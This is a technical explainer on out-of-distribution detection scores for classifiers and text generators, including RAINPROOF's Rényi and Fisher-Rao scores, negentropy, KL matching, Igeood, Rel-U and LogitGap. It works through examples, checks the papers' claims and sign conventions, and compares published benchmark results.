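When two distributions are close together, the measures nearly agree. Picot and colleagues show that KL is approximately ½d² in this case. In the example, ½d² is 0.088, which lies between the KL values for the two directions. A more general result in van Erven and Harremoës's review implies that Rényi divergence of order α is approximately (α/2)d². Changing α therefore multiplies every score by roughly the same constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The choice of measure matters mainly when the output distribution is far from the reference.

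### Rényi divergence is not an f-divergence

Darrin and colleagues write that Rényi divergences belong to the family of f-divergences. This is nearly right. An f-divergence has the form

Σ_i q_i f(p_i / q_i)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL is one, with f(t) = t log t. The sum inside Rényi divergence can be written as Σ q_i (p_i / q_i)^α, which has the right form apart from a constant and, for α below 1, a change of sign. But Rényi divergence then takes the logarithm of the whole sum, and the result no longer has that form. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states the relationship correctly: Rényi divergence is a strictly increasing function of the power divergence, which is an f-divergence.

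For a single comparison, the distinction makes no difference to a detector, because a strictly increasing function preserves the ranking. It can matter after averaging over tokens, since the mean of the logarithms may rank outputs differently from the mean of the sums. It also matters when applying theorems about f-divergences. For example, every f-divergence is convex in p, so the divergence of a mixture of two distributions from q is never larger than the average of their separate divergences. Van Erven and Harremoës show that this can fail for Rényi divergence when α is above 1.

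### What happens at α = 0

The other error is more practical. In two figure captions, Darrin and colleagues say that α = 0 amounts to counting the elements that are non-zero in both distributions. As α falls to 0, p_i^α approaches 1 for every outcome that is possible under p, however unlikely it is. What remains of the sum is the total probability that q gives to those outcomes:

D_0(p‖q) = −log Σ_{i: p_i > 0} q_i

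D_0 adds up the probabilities q gives to the tokens that are possible under p, so the sum reflects a simple count of those tokens only if q is uniform. Softmax never produces an exact zero, because an exponential is always positive. Every token is therefore possible under p, the sum is 1, and D_0 is zero for any two softmax outputs. A detector using D_0 would give every input the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

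Rounding can still produce exact zeros. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 17 below the highest one. D_0 could then be positive, but its value would depend on the number format as well as the model.

Values of α slightly above 0 behave very differently. Van Erven and Harremoës give an identity for orders between 0 and 1:

D_α(p‖q) = α/(1 − α) · D_{1−α}(q‖p)

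As α approaches 0, the divergence on the right approaches KL(q‖p), so D_α(p‖q) is approximately α times KL(q‖p). In the example, D_0.1 divided by 0.1 is 0.0915, and KL(q‖p) is 0.0920. The scores all shrink towards zero by about the same factor, so a detector with a very small α ranks inputs almost exactly as KL(q‖p) would, even after averaging over tokens.

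## How can an input be scored without reference examples?

A detector with no stored examples needs a reference distribution that can be specified in advance. Darrin and colleagues use the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the N tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/N, so their no-reference score needs only the model's output distributions for the text it has just generated.

### The score, step by step

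1. The model generates its output of n tokens as usual, and the detector keeps the output distribution p_t from each step.
2. The detector measures how far each p_t is from uniform, using either Rényi divergence or Fisher-Rao distance.
3. It averages these values over the output: a(x) = (1/n) Σ_t D_α(p_t‖u).
4. It flags the input if a(x) exceeds a threshold γ.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the output is two tokens long, with distributions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Their KL divergences from uniform are 1.22 and 0.11 nats, so the score, which is their average, is 0.66.

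Darrin and colleagues set the threshold γ using only in-distribution data, so that at least 80% of it passes. They don't have to guess what OOD inputs will look like, but the threshold can reject up to one in five normal inputs. They consider this realistic because even carefully built datasets may contain many outliers. The score took about 2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for MSP, and it needs no extra memory.

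The detector has to measure the divergence before averaging. Darrin and colleagues tried averaging the distributions first and then measuring how far the result was from uniform, and found that this couldn't identify OOD inputs. They suspect that averaging destroys the information about uncertainty at each step. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. One output has the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model is certain at both steps. Another has (0.5, 0.5) twice, so the model is completely uncertain at both. Both outputs average to (0.5, 0.5), which is uniform. Averaging the divergences instead gives 0.69 for the first output and 0 for the second.

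### Divergence from uniform is entropy with the sign reversed

Setting every q_i to 1/N in the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(p‖u) = Σ_i p_i log(N p_i) = log N + Σ_i p_i log p_i = log N − H(p)

The same substitution works for Rényi divergence. Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(p) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ_i p_i^α

and therefore

D_α(p‖u) = 1/(α − 1) · log(N^(α−1) Σ_i p_i^α) = log N − H_α(p)

This quantity is called negentropy. Because log N is the same for every input to a given model, ranking inputs by divergence from uniform gives the reverse of ranking them by entropy, even after averaging over tokens. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) lists mean token entropy and RAINPROOF's Rényi score as separate methods, but at α = 1 and the same temperature, each can be computed from the other.

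The constant matters when an operator changes models. It is 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for one of 128,000, so the operator can't reuse one model's threshold for the other without adjusting it.

Several familiar scores belong to this family. As α approaches infinity, D_α(p‖u) approaches log N + log max p_i, which ranks single distributions exactly as MSP does. The table gives the values for the two distributions in the first example.

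| Order α | Equivalent score for a single distribution | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fisher-Rao distance from uniform | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Sum of squared probabilities | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| ∞ | MSP | 1.36 | 0.47 |

The choice between these scores may matter little when there are few classes. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares entropy with MSP on classifiers of ten kinds of objects, trained in six ways. Entropy had the higher AUROC every time, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points. The training method mattered much more. When the OOD images were photographs of house numbers, entropy had an AUROC of 88.4% with the standard training loss and 94.9% with the paper's new one. In some runs, classifiers trained with the standard loss confidently assigned house numbers to object classes, so entropy was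 nearly the same for house numbers as for in-distribution images.

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) attributes this kind of failure to the standard loss, which tends to produce distributions with too little entropy. In an earlier paper with the same title (2019), training classifiers to produce flatter outputs also improved detection on every OOD dataset tested.

### GEN, DOCTOR and GradNorm

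GEN, short for generalized entropy, is a score for image classifiers with many classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives it as

GEN(x) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} p_(k)^β (1 − p_(k))^β

where p_(k) is the k-th largest probability, β is an exponent between 0 and 1, and M is the number of classes to include. In this form, a higher value means a flatter distribution and a more suspicious input. A small β makes the score sensitive to unlikely classes. At β = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87, and a class with a probability of 0.001 still contributes 0.50. Without the limit M, thousands of very unlikely classes could swamp the few that matter.

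The limit also means that GEN doesn't strictly measure closeness to uniform. With 1,000 classes, M = 100 and β = 0.1, a uniform distribution scores about 50, while one spread evenly over only 100 classes scores about 63. But the limit is useful for text generators when an operator exposes only the twenty most likely tokens at each step, because a user can then calculate GEN exactly with M = 20 but can only approximate the entropy of the whole vocabulary.

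DOCTOR has a different purpose. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, wanted to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is OOD. Their main score uses the sum of squared probabilities,

g(x) = Σ_i p_i²

DOCTOR uses g(x), the probability that two labels drawn independently from the output distribution p would match. It rejects a prediction when (1 − g(x))/g(x) is above a threshold, so it rejects flat outputs. The Rényi divergence of order 2 between p and the uniform distribution u over N labels is D_2(p‖u) = log N + log g(x). A detector that rejects inputs with high divergence therefore uses the same ranking as DOCTOR but rejects from the opposite end.

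Granese and colleagues justify the score with bounds on the probability of error. If the output probabilities are right, the probability of error lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the bounds are 3.0% and 5.9%, and the actual probability of error is 3%. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), they are 45% and 70%, and the actual value is 60%. When the output probabilities are wrong, the interval widens by an amount that depends on their KL divergence from the true ones. Granese and colleagues expect this amount to be small if the classifier generalizes well. But they expect this only on average over the data the classifier was built for, so the bounds offer little assurance about OOD inputs.

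GradNorm, another score for image classifiers, starts from the reverse divergence:

KL(u‖p) = −log N − (1/N) Σ_i log p_i

This gives every class equal weight, so very unlikely classes have a large effect. It is 2.08 for the first example distribution and 0.12 for the second. GradNorm doesn't use this value directly. It measures how strongly the divergence would change if the weights of the classifier's last layer changed. The derivative with respect to each logit is p_i − 1/N, so adding up the absolute derivatives for all the last layer's weights gives

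Σ_i |p_i − 1/N| × Σ_j |f_j(x)|

where f_j(x) are the features that enter the last layer. The first factor is 1.44 for the first distribution and 0.40 for the second. The second factor requires access to internal activations, so output probabilities alone aren't enough. GradNorm treats small values as a sign of an OOD input.

### The recommended settings mostly measure the tail

Darrin and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of T = 2, and found this score less sensitive to temperature than MSP or energy. These settings give unlikely tokens far more influence than they have in the small examples. At T = 2, each probability is proportional to the square root of its value at T = 1, and α = 0.5 takes the square root again.

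The effect is large for a realistic vocabulary. The table shows three invented distributions over 50,001 tokens.

| Distribution at T = 1 | KL from uniform, T = 1 | D_0.5 from uniform, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.9995, all others at 10⁻⁸ | 10.81 | 0.18 |
| Two tokens at 0.49975, all others at about 10⁻⁸ | 10.12 | 0.24 |
| One token at 0.999995, all others at 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.82 | 1.09 |

The KL divergence is almost the same for the first and third distributions, because the model is nearly certain in both. With the recommended settings, the third is six times as far from uniform as the first, although the two differ only in how they divide less than a tenth of a percent of the probability.

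The second distribution splits the probability between two equally good tokens, so it has more entropy than the first at T = 1. With the recommended settings, however, it is further from uniform. At T = 2, its two good tokens together have 22% of the probability, while the single good token in the first distribution has 17%. The recommended score therefore can't be read simply as the model's confidence in its top choice. This may help with text, where two synonyms often fit equally well, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

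### Which end of the scale should the detector flag?

As written, RAINPROOF's rule flags inputs whose output distributions are far from uniform. At T = 1, it would flag (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) before (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so it would treat confidence as evidence that an input is OOD. MSP, entropy, GEN, DOCTOR and GradNorm all do the opposite. Probability-based methods usually assume that OOD inputs tend to receive distributions with higher entropy, according to the documentation of pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors. Granese and colleagues also expect flatter outputs for OOD inputs in *DOCTOR*, which shares an author, Pablo Piantanida, with *RAINPROOF*.

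Some researchers build this assumption into training. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) describes a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. On OOD pixels, training minimizes the average negative log-probability over all classes, which equals KL(u‖p) plus a constant and so pushes the output towards uniform. Uniform is then the reference for abnormal inputs, and an output close to it should be flagged as OOD.

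A detector would fail if its score were applied in the wrong direction, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.88 into 0.12. Darrin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting changes of language. The literal rule could achieve that only if unfamiliar languages moved the output probabilities further from uniform.

The paper describes the score inconsistently. Its introduction calls negentropy "a measure of normality", which implies that normal inputs should have high values, but its definition of the score says that OOD inputs should have high values. The paper also describes negentropy as the model's average uncertainty, although negentropy falls as uncertainty rises.

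The appendix mixes conventions too. Its MSP and Mahalanobis formulas are confidences, while its energy and likelihood formulas are anomaly scores. Under its definition of the precision-recall curve, another way to summarize a detector's performance, inputs that score *below* the threshold count as OOD. Its reversed definition of AUROC may therefore follow the same convention rather than be an isolated misprint. The convention isn't unusual; cleanlab, a library for finding problems in datasets, also gives less typical examples lower OOD scores.

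Darrin and colleagues released their code as a library called ToddBenchmark, and the plus and minus signs in it would show which direction they used. Readers can only infer the direction from the published results. The table shows how each score was related to BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human version on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are for in-distribution sentences in the tests of domain shift. The last column shows how average BLEU changed after each detector discarded about a fifth of those sentences.

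| Score | Correlation with BLEU | Change in BLEU after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RAINPROOF, Rényi | −0.22 | +2.1 |
| RAINPROOF, Fisher-Rao | −0.25 | +3.0 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.45 | +3.8 |
| Energy | +0.20 | +2.6 |
| MSP | +0.16 | −1.3 |

Translations with higher likelihood scores were better. Darrin and colleagues interpret this as higher likelihood going with higher quality, so their likelihood score must have had the opposite sign to the printed formula. Translations with higher RAINPROOF scores were worse. If those scores had measured distance from uniform as written, confident outputs would have been better according to likelihood but worse according to RAINPROOF. The simplest explanation is that the experiments reversed the sign of RAINPROOF's scores, so that flatter outputs scored higher.

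The filtering results fit this explanation. Discarding sentences with high RAINPROOF scores would remove the worse translations and raise average BLEU, and the average did rise. MSP is the exception in the table. Higher MSP values went with better translations, yet filtering lowered the average. This would happen if the detector discarded the most confident translations, in which case MSP filtered poorly at least partly because the detector used the wrong end of the scale.

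The inference about RAINPROOF isn't conclusive, because the recommended settings put so much weight on the tail. As the two-synonym example showed, a distribution can have more entropy at T = 1 and still be further from uniform at T = 2. Likelihood and RAINPROOF could therefore disagree without any change of sign. Anyone implementing the score should check its direction on ordinary inputs with known translations. If translation quality rises with the score, the detector should flag low values.

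### Is uniform a sensible reference for language?

Darrin and colleagues first call the uniform distribution a "natural choice" and later acknowledge that it is ad hoc. Using it requires no knowledge of the model or its data. But no competent text generator produces uniform distributions on normal inputs, so the uniform distribution is only a fixed point for measuring how concentrated an output is, not a description of normal behavior.

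A good next-token distribution may be sharp or broad. When a Spanish-to-English model has written "Buenos", the next token is almost certainly "Aires". At the start of a sentence, several openings may be equally good. Vashurin and colleagues note that a language model's probabilities mix several kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about how to word the same meaning. Uncertainty about wording raises the entropy but is usually irrelevant to whether the answer is right. A text with many names and fixed phrases can therefore have a lower average entropy than a conversational one, even if the model handles both equally well.

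OOD inputs can also make the output distribution sharper, as may have happened when the Spanish-to-English model copied Catalan sentences or repeated the letter a. The literal rule might catch these cases, but a detector that flags high entropy would miss them. When a model mistranslates and spreads probability across several wrong words, the high-entropy detector might catch the error, but the literal rule would miss it.

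Darrin and colleagues mention one-hot distributions, which give a single token all the probability, as another possible reference. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence of p from a one-hot distribution on token k is

D_α(p‖one-hot) = α/(1 − α) · (−log p_k)

If k is the most likely token, divergence from a one-hot reference at k ranks single distributions as MSP does. If k is the token the model wrote, averaging the divergence over the output gives sequence likelihood multiplied by a constant. With this reference, a large divergence means low confidence, so flagging outputs far from it works in the usual direction. But every reasonable choice between synonyms also counts as a departure from normal.

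A simple alternative is to flag both unusually flat and unusually sharp outputs. The in-distribution data that Darrin and colleagues use to set one threshold could set two, for example by rejecting the lowest and highest 10% of scores. This would avoid having to decide in advance whether to flag flat or sharp outputs, but it would catch fewer OOD inputs if they all fell at the same end. It would also still score each output only by its average concentration, so two outputs with the same average would get the same score even if the model had spread its probability over completely different words.

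## How do image classifiers compare an output with stored class profiles?

A classifier output of 65% cat and 33% dog is exactly as far from the uniform distribution as an output of 65% cat and 33% truck. Only the second is unusual, because cats look like dogs but not like trucks. To tell the two outputs apart, a detector needs a record of normal outputs.

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a detector can easily store one typical output distribution, or profile, for each class. KL matching and Igeood compare a new output with these profiles, using different measures of distance. A related method, Rel-U, learns a weight for each pair of classes instead.

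### KL matching

Hendrycks and colleagues described KL matching in an appendix to their paper on MaxLogit. They had observed that classifiers are routinely confident about some classes and unsure about others, so the same top probability can be normal for one class and suspicious for another. The method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out normal images.
2. Group the images by predicted class. This requires no true labels.
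3. Average the output distributions in each group k to get its profile, d_k.
4. Score a new image by the KL divergence of its output p from the closest profile: a(x) = min_k KL(p‖d_k).

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the classifier predicts "cat" for two held-out images, with outputs (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.37, 0.03). The cat profile is their average, (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). Let the dog profile be (0.25, 0.73, 0.02) and the truck profile (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The table gives the divergence of three new outputs from each profile.

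| Output (cat, dog, truck) | From cat | From dog | From truck | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.359 | 3.789 | 0.006 |
| 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 | 0.824 | 1.474 | 2.368 | 0.824 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.289 | 1.289 | 4.447 | 0.289 |

The cat-dog and cat-truck outputs have the same MSP and entropy, but KL matching gives the cat-truck output a score more than a hundred times higher. Most of that score comes from the truck probability, which is 0.33 in the output and 0.02 in the cat profile.

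One weakness, shown in the last row, is that a very clear picture of a cat gets a much higher score than an ambiguous one, because the classifier is more confident about it than about the average cat. Because the profile is an average, it also may not resemble any real output. If half of all cat pictures get a top probability of 0.99 and the other half get 0.50, the profile falls between the two groups.

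Storage and computation grow with the square of the number of classes, because a detector for K classes compares each output with K profiles of K probabilities each. Three classes require 9 stored numbers, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, require a million. A text generator with one profile for each of 50,000 tokens would need 2.5 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and would have to repeat the comparison for every token it generates. Building the profiles also requires data. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so even if a detector used every image, each profile would average only about 50 outputs.

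Hendrycks and colleagues tested KL matching on an ImageNet classifier with six kinds of OOD images. KL matching had an average AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for MaxLogit. But its lead came from artificial images of blobs, where it scored 99% and MaxLogit scored 79%. On the three sets of real photographs, KL matching averaged 81% and MaxLogit 82%. On a scene classifier, both methods averaged 85.8% over all the OOD images. The researchers concluded that the two methods perform similarly and preferred MaxLogit because it needs less data.

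KL matching did have one advantage in the ImageNet test, a better area under the precision-recall curve on all three sets of photographs. This measure is higher when the images a detector ranks as most anomalous really are OOD, so the advantage could matter to someone who has time to inspect only a few flagged images. On pictures of textures, KL matching scored 48% and MaxLogit 36%. The advantage nearly disappeared with the scene classifier, where the figures for textures were 12% and 11%.

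### Igeood

Igeood, the method of Gomes and colleagues, uses Fisher-Rao distance. It groups training images by their true label, y, and for each group finds the distribution c_y with the smallest average distance d from the group's outputs. Because c_y minimizes the average distance rather than average squared distance, it behaves like a median, so a few unusual images have limited influence on it.

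After an 83-second pass through the training images, finding these centroids took 1.2 seconds for a classifier with 10 classes and 11 seconds for one with 100. Scoring a new image took 66 microseconds with 10 classes and 171 microseconds with 100. The classifiers themselves took about 20 to 30 milliseconds per image, so the quadratic scaling adds negligible time at this scale.

The obvious score would be the distance to the nearest centroid. Gomes and colleagues use the sum of the distances to all of them:

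S(x) = Σ_y d(p, c_y)

A high sum indicates a normal image, so the anomaly score is −S(x). A confident output has a high sum because it is close to one centroid and far from all the others. Suppose there are three classes and each centroid assigns all its probability to its own class. An output that assigns all its probability to one class is at distance 0 from that class's centroid and at the maximum distance, π, from the other two, so its sum is 6.28. A uniform output is 1.91 from each centroid, so its sum is 5.73.

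Gomes and colleagues suggest that the sum works better because it uses information about every class, while the minimum discards most of it. They compared the sum and the minimum using both Fisher-Rao distance and KL divergence. The table gives the average percentage of OOD images that each version rejected when it accepted 95% of normal images. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

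| Measure | Combination | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao | Sum | 65.6 | 20.7 | 72.1 |
| Fisher-Rao | Minimum | 61.4 | 17.6 | 71.4 |
| KL | Sum | 65.3 | 20.6 | 71.5 |
| KL | Minimum | 65.3 | 16.8 | 62.3 |

With sums, Fisher-Rao beats KL by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the choice of measure hardly matters. The choice between sum and minimum matters more, though the sum isn't always better. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the Fisher-Rao minimum rejected 46.9% of texture images and the sum only 35.8%.

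Gomes and colleagues also compared Igeood with simple scores that use only the classifier's outputs. They used two network architectures and the same three training datasets, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets.

| Score | Average AUROC (%) | OOD images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 84.8 | 50.3 |
| Energy | 85.2 | 51.1 |
| Igeood | 85.7 | 51.6 |

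Igeood's lead over energy is half a point on both metrics. MSP had the best AUROC for both house-number classifiers, even though it was the only score without a temperature tuned on a separate OOD dataset. The random seed used in training had a larger effect than the choice among the tuned scores. When Gomes and colleagues trained one of the CIFAR-10 networks with five random seeds, Igeood's AUROC averaged 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. ODIN averaged 91.1% and energy 90.6%, with similar standard deviations.

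Adding features from the hidden layers made a much bigger difference. That version of Igeood had an average AUROC of 93.4%, even though it was tuned on deliberately altered training images rather than OOD images. Igeood was apparently limited by the information in the outputs, not by how it measured distance.

### Rel-U

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, set out to find a classifier's mistakes rather than OOD inputs. Their measure, Rel-U, is

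s(x) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i p_j

where d_ij is a learned weight for the pair of classes i and j. This is the average weight of two labels drawn independently from the output distribution. The weight of a class paired with itself is zero, so an output that is certain of one class scores zero. If every other weight is 1, the formula becomes 1 − Σ p_i², which ranks inputs as DOCTOR does.

Dadalto and colleagues object that DOCTOR and entropy ignore which labels are involved and give low uncertainty to confident mistakes. They learn the weights from images that the classifier got right and images that it got wrong. The solution has a direct formula, apart from an overall scale:

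d_ij = max(0, λ · E_wrong[p_i p_j] − (1 − λ) · E_right[p_i p_j]) for i ≠ j

E is an average over either the wrong or the right answers, and λ sets the balance between the two averages. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the model splits probability between them more in wrong answers than in right ones.

This can produce the opposite ranking to KL matching. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the product of the cat and dog probabilities averages 0.20 in wrong answers and 0.05 in right ones. Products involving trucks average 0.002 in wrong answers and 0.001 in right ones, because the classifier rarely confuses trucks with animals. If the cat-dog weight is scaled to 1, the cat-truck and dog-truck weights are each about 0.007.

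| Output (cat, dog, truck) | KL matching | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.43 |
| 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 | 0.824 | 0.03 |

Both rankings are reasonable for their purpose. The cat-dog output is a typical source of mistakes but doesn't signal an unfamiliar image. The cat-truck output does signal one, but Rel-U gives it little weight because the training examples contained few like it. Someone who used Rel-U to detect OOD inputs without changing its training examples could therefore miss the strangest outputs.

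Dadalto and colleagues note that the same method can separate any two groups, given examples of each. A developer could replace the wrong answers with OOD images, but would then need to know roughly what kind of OOD images to expect.

In their main test, Dadalto and colleagues compared Rel-U with MSP, ODIN and DOCTOR on 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. They set each detector to accept 95% of correct answers and measured how many mistakes it also accepted. Rel-U did best in 11 of the 20 cases, while the AUROC values were similar for all the methods. Rel-U needs hundreds or a few thousand labeled examples, so the gain has a price. (Their printed decision rule flags *low* scores, although the weights are designed to give mistakes high ones, so anyone implementing it should reverse the inequality.)

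### LogitGap and GEN

Newer scores don't use class profiles. LogitGap measures the average gap between the top logit and the others, and relies on that gap being larger for normal images than for OOD images. Liang and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's top logit averaged 9.0 for normal images and 5.5 for images of house numbers, while its other logits averaged −0.1 and 0.8, respectively. The average gap was therefore about 9.1 for normal images and 4.7 for house numbers.

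If LogitGap includes every class, it ranks images much as MSP does at a very high temperature, since both then depend on the sum of the gaps. Liang and colleagues prove that, for logits between −1 and 1, LogitGap does at least as well as MSP when the temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must be above 1,998, and the two scores rank images almost identically at such temperatures. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer LogitGap to MSP at ordinary temperatures.

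Leaving out the least likely classes is the more useful change. Liang and colleagues found that the lowest logits were much the same for normal and OOD images and mostly added noise. They recommend keeping the top 20% of classes when there are many and the top 50% when there are few. They can also choose the number automatically, using 100 normal images and artificial OOD examples made by blending the features of those images and sometimes adding noise. For ImageNet, they kept 88 of the 1,000 classes this way.

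Their tests also provide a recent comparison with KL matching. The table gives results for two ResNet-50 classifiers, averaged over five OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100. "OOD accepted" is the percentage of OOD images that pass when the detector accepts 95% of normal images, so lower is better.

| Score | ImageNet AUROC (%) | ImageNet OOD accepted (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 OOD accepted (%) |
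|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 49.1 | 78.6 | 57.4 |
| MaxLogit | 84.3 | 50.1 | 80.1 | 56.3 |
| KL matching | 83.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| LogitGap | 84.7 | 47.6 | 80.3 | 55.4 |

KL matching was the worst of the four methods on every average. On ImageNet, it had a lower AUROC than MSP on all five OOD datasets and beat MaxLogit on only one. It also lost its earlier advantage on textures, accepting 52% of them while MaxLogit accepted 46%.

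The results for individual datasets were more mixed on CIFAR-100. KL matching accepted 85% of CIFAR-10 images, while MSP accepted 59%. But KL matching accepted only 50% of house numbers, fewer than any of the other three scores did. A developer who tested it only on house numbers could easily conclude that profiles were worth storing.

On ImageNet, LogitGap's AUROC was only 0.03 percentage points higher than MSP's. Its advantage was larger with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. With CLIP, LogitGap averaged 79.2% on three difficult OOD datasets, compared with 77.2% for MSP.

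The generalized entropy score (GEN) also needs no stored class profiles. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) found that combining it with methods that use internal features or training statistics improved detection further. Their tests covered six network architectures, with ImageNet as the normal data and four main OOD datasets.

Liang and colleagues later included GEN in two of their own comparisons. On CIFAR-10, GEN had an average AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 89.8% for MSP and 90.6% for LogitGap. But at the threshold they used, GEN accepted 41% of OOD images, more than MSP (37%) or LogitGap (35%). On a collection of environmental sounds, GEN beat MSP on both metrics, with an AUROC of 95.6% against 94.9%. LogitGap again had the highest AUROC, at 96.2%.

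### No score wins everywhere

These differences of a point or two may not carry over to another classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores across different architectures, training methods and degrees of shift. It shows how the best simple score depends on the task, but it doesn't include KL matching or Igeood.

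GEN and MSP were among the best scores for finding mistakes on normal images, on both older convolutional networks and newer vision transformers. Energy and MaxLogit did best on the convolutional networks for OOD images that resembled the training data. Scores based on internal features became more competitive as the OOD images became less similar to that data. A different set of scores did best on the vision transformers. Many of them measure how well a simplified description of normal features can reproduce a new image's features.

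The same paper describes an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied only the training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that none was best for every version. A published ranking of detectors is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on a classifier trained differently.

*A Systematic Analysis* also tests whether measurements of a network's features can predict a shortlist of scores that will suit it. For one convolutional architecture, the best score on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the strongest fixed choice did. For ImageNet models, however, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size.

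### When are profiles worth storing?

Profiles of output probabilities can only help if the shape of a normal output differs between classes. If every profile had one high probability for its own class and equal probabilities for all the others, swapping the dog and truck probabilities in an output would not change its KL matching or Igeood score. Both methods would then measure little more than how concentrated the output was, which MSP or entropy can measure without any stored data.

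Real classes do differ, and this can matter in two situations. One is when some classes are much harder than others. When a model splits probability between similar dog breeds, the MSP is low, but KL matching compares the output with profiles that are split in the same way. The other is when OOD images produce combinations of labels that normal images don't, as in the cat-truck example. The blobs in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues may have done this, though the published scores don't show which labels were involved.

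Comparing outputs with profiles fails to detect an OOD image whose output closely matches a profile. For example, a picture of a wolf might get exactly the probabilities in the dog profile, (0.25, 0.73, 0.02). KL matching would give it a score of zero, the most normal score possible. MSP would rate it as more suspicious than a clear picture of a dog, because its top probability is only 0.73.

On current evidence, MSP and LogitGap are better starting points than KL matching for someone who has only the output probabilities. Both are quick to compute and need no stored profile. Profiles are worth trying if the classes vary widely in difficulty and each class has enough normal images, but any test of them should include several kinds of OOD images.

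The case for profiles is stronger when internal activations are available. Mahalanobis distance is also a profile method, since it uses stored class averages. In the ImageNet tests in *A Systematic Analysis*, a version that first rescales the features to a standard length was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the original version.

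## How is a generated text compared with a reference set?

A text generator has no short list of classes to profile, so when reference examples are available, RAINPROOF stores one distribution for each known-good text. It scores a new text by its divergence from the closest stored distribution. Darrin and colleagues call this an information projection, but the detector has weaker guarantees than the mathematical theory the term comes from.

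### Information projection

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treats KL divergence as a counterpart of squared distance in ordinary geometry. The information projection of a distribution Q onto a set Π of distributions is the member of Π with the smallest divergence from Q:

P* = argmin_{P ∈ Π} KL(P‖Q)

For example, let Q be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and let Π contain every coin that lands heads at least 70% of the time. The projection is (0.7, 0.3), and its divergence from Q is 0.082.

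This Π is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. With a finite number of outcomes, all possible under Q, a convex set that includes its own boundary always has exactly one projection. The projection also satisfies a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ KL(P‖P*) + KL(P*‖Q) for every P in Π

If a member of the set is almost as close to Q as P* is, it must therefore be close to P*. Van Erven and Harremoës note that this inequality fails for Rényi divergence of any order α other than 1, unless the set is convex in a different sense that depends on α. *Projection Theorems for the Rényi Divergence on α-Convex Sets* (Kumar and Sason, 2015) gives a condition under which such a set has a projection.

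Sanov's theorem, a result about the probability of rare events, links the projection P* to sampling. If n independent outcomes are drawn from Q, and Q lies outside Π, the probability that their observed frequencies fall inside Π shrinks roughly as exp(−n · KL(P*‖Q)). For at least 70 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, this gives about 1 in 3,700. The true probability is about 1 in 25,000, because the theorem gives only the exponential rate. When the rare event happens, the frequencies are usually close to P*, so most runs with at least 70 heads have exactly 70.

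### RAINPROOF's reference score

The method has four steps:

1. In advance, run the model on each input in the reference set and average the output distributions from all the steps of its answer. This gives one stored vector per text.
2. Do the same for the new input x, which gives the average p̄(x).
3. Find the smallest divergence from any stored vector s: a(x) = min_s D_α(s‖p̄(x)). Fisher-Rao distance can replace Rényi divergence.
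4. Flag the input if a(x) exceeds the threshold γ.

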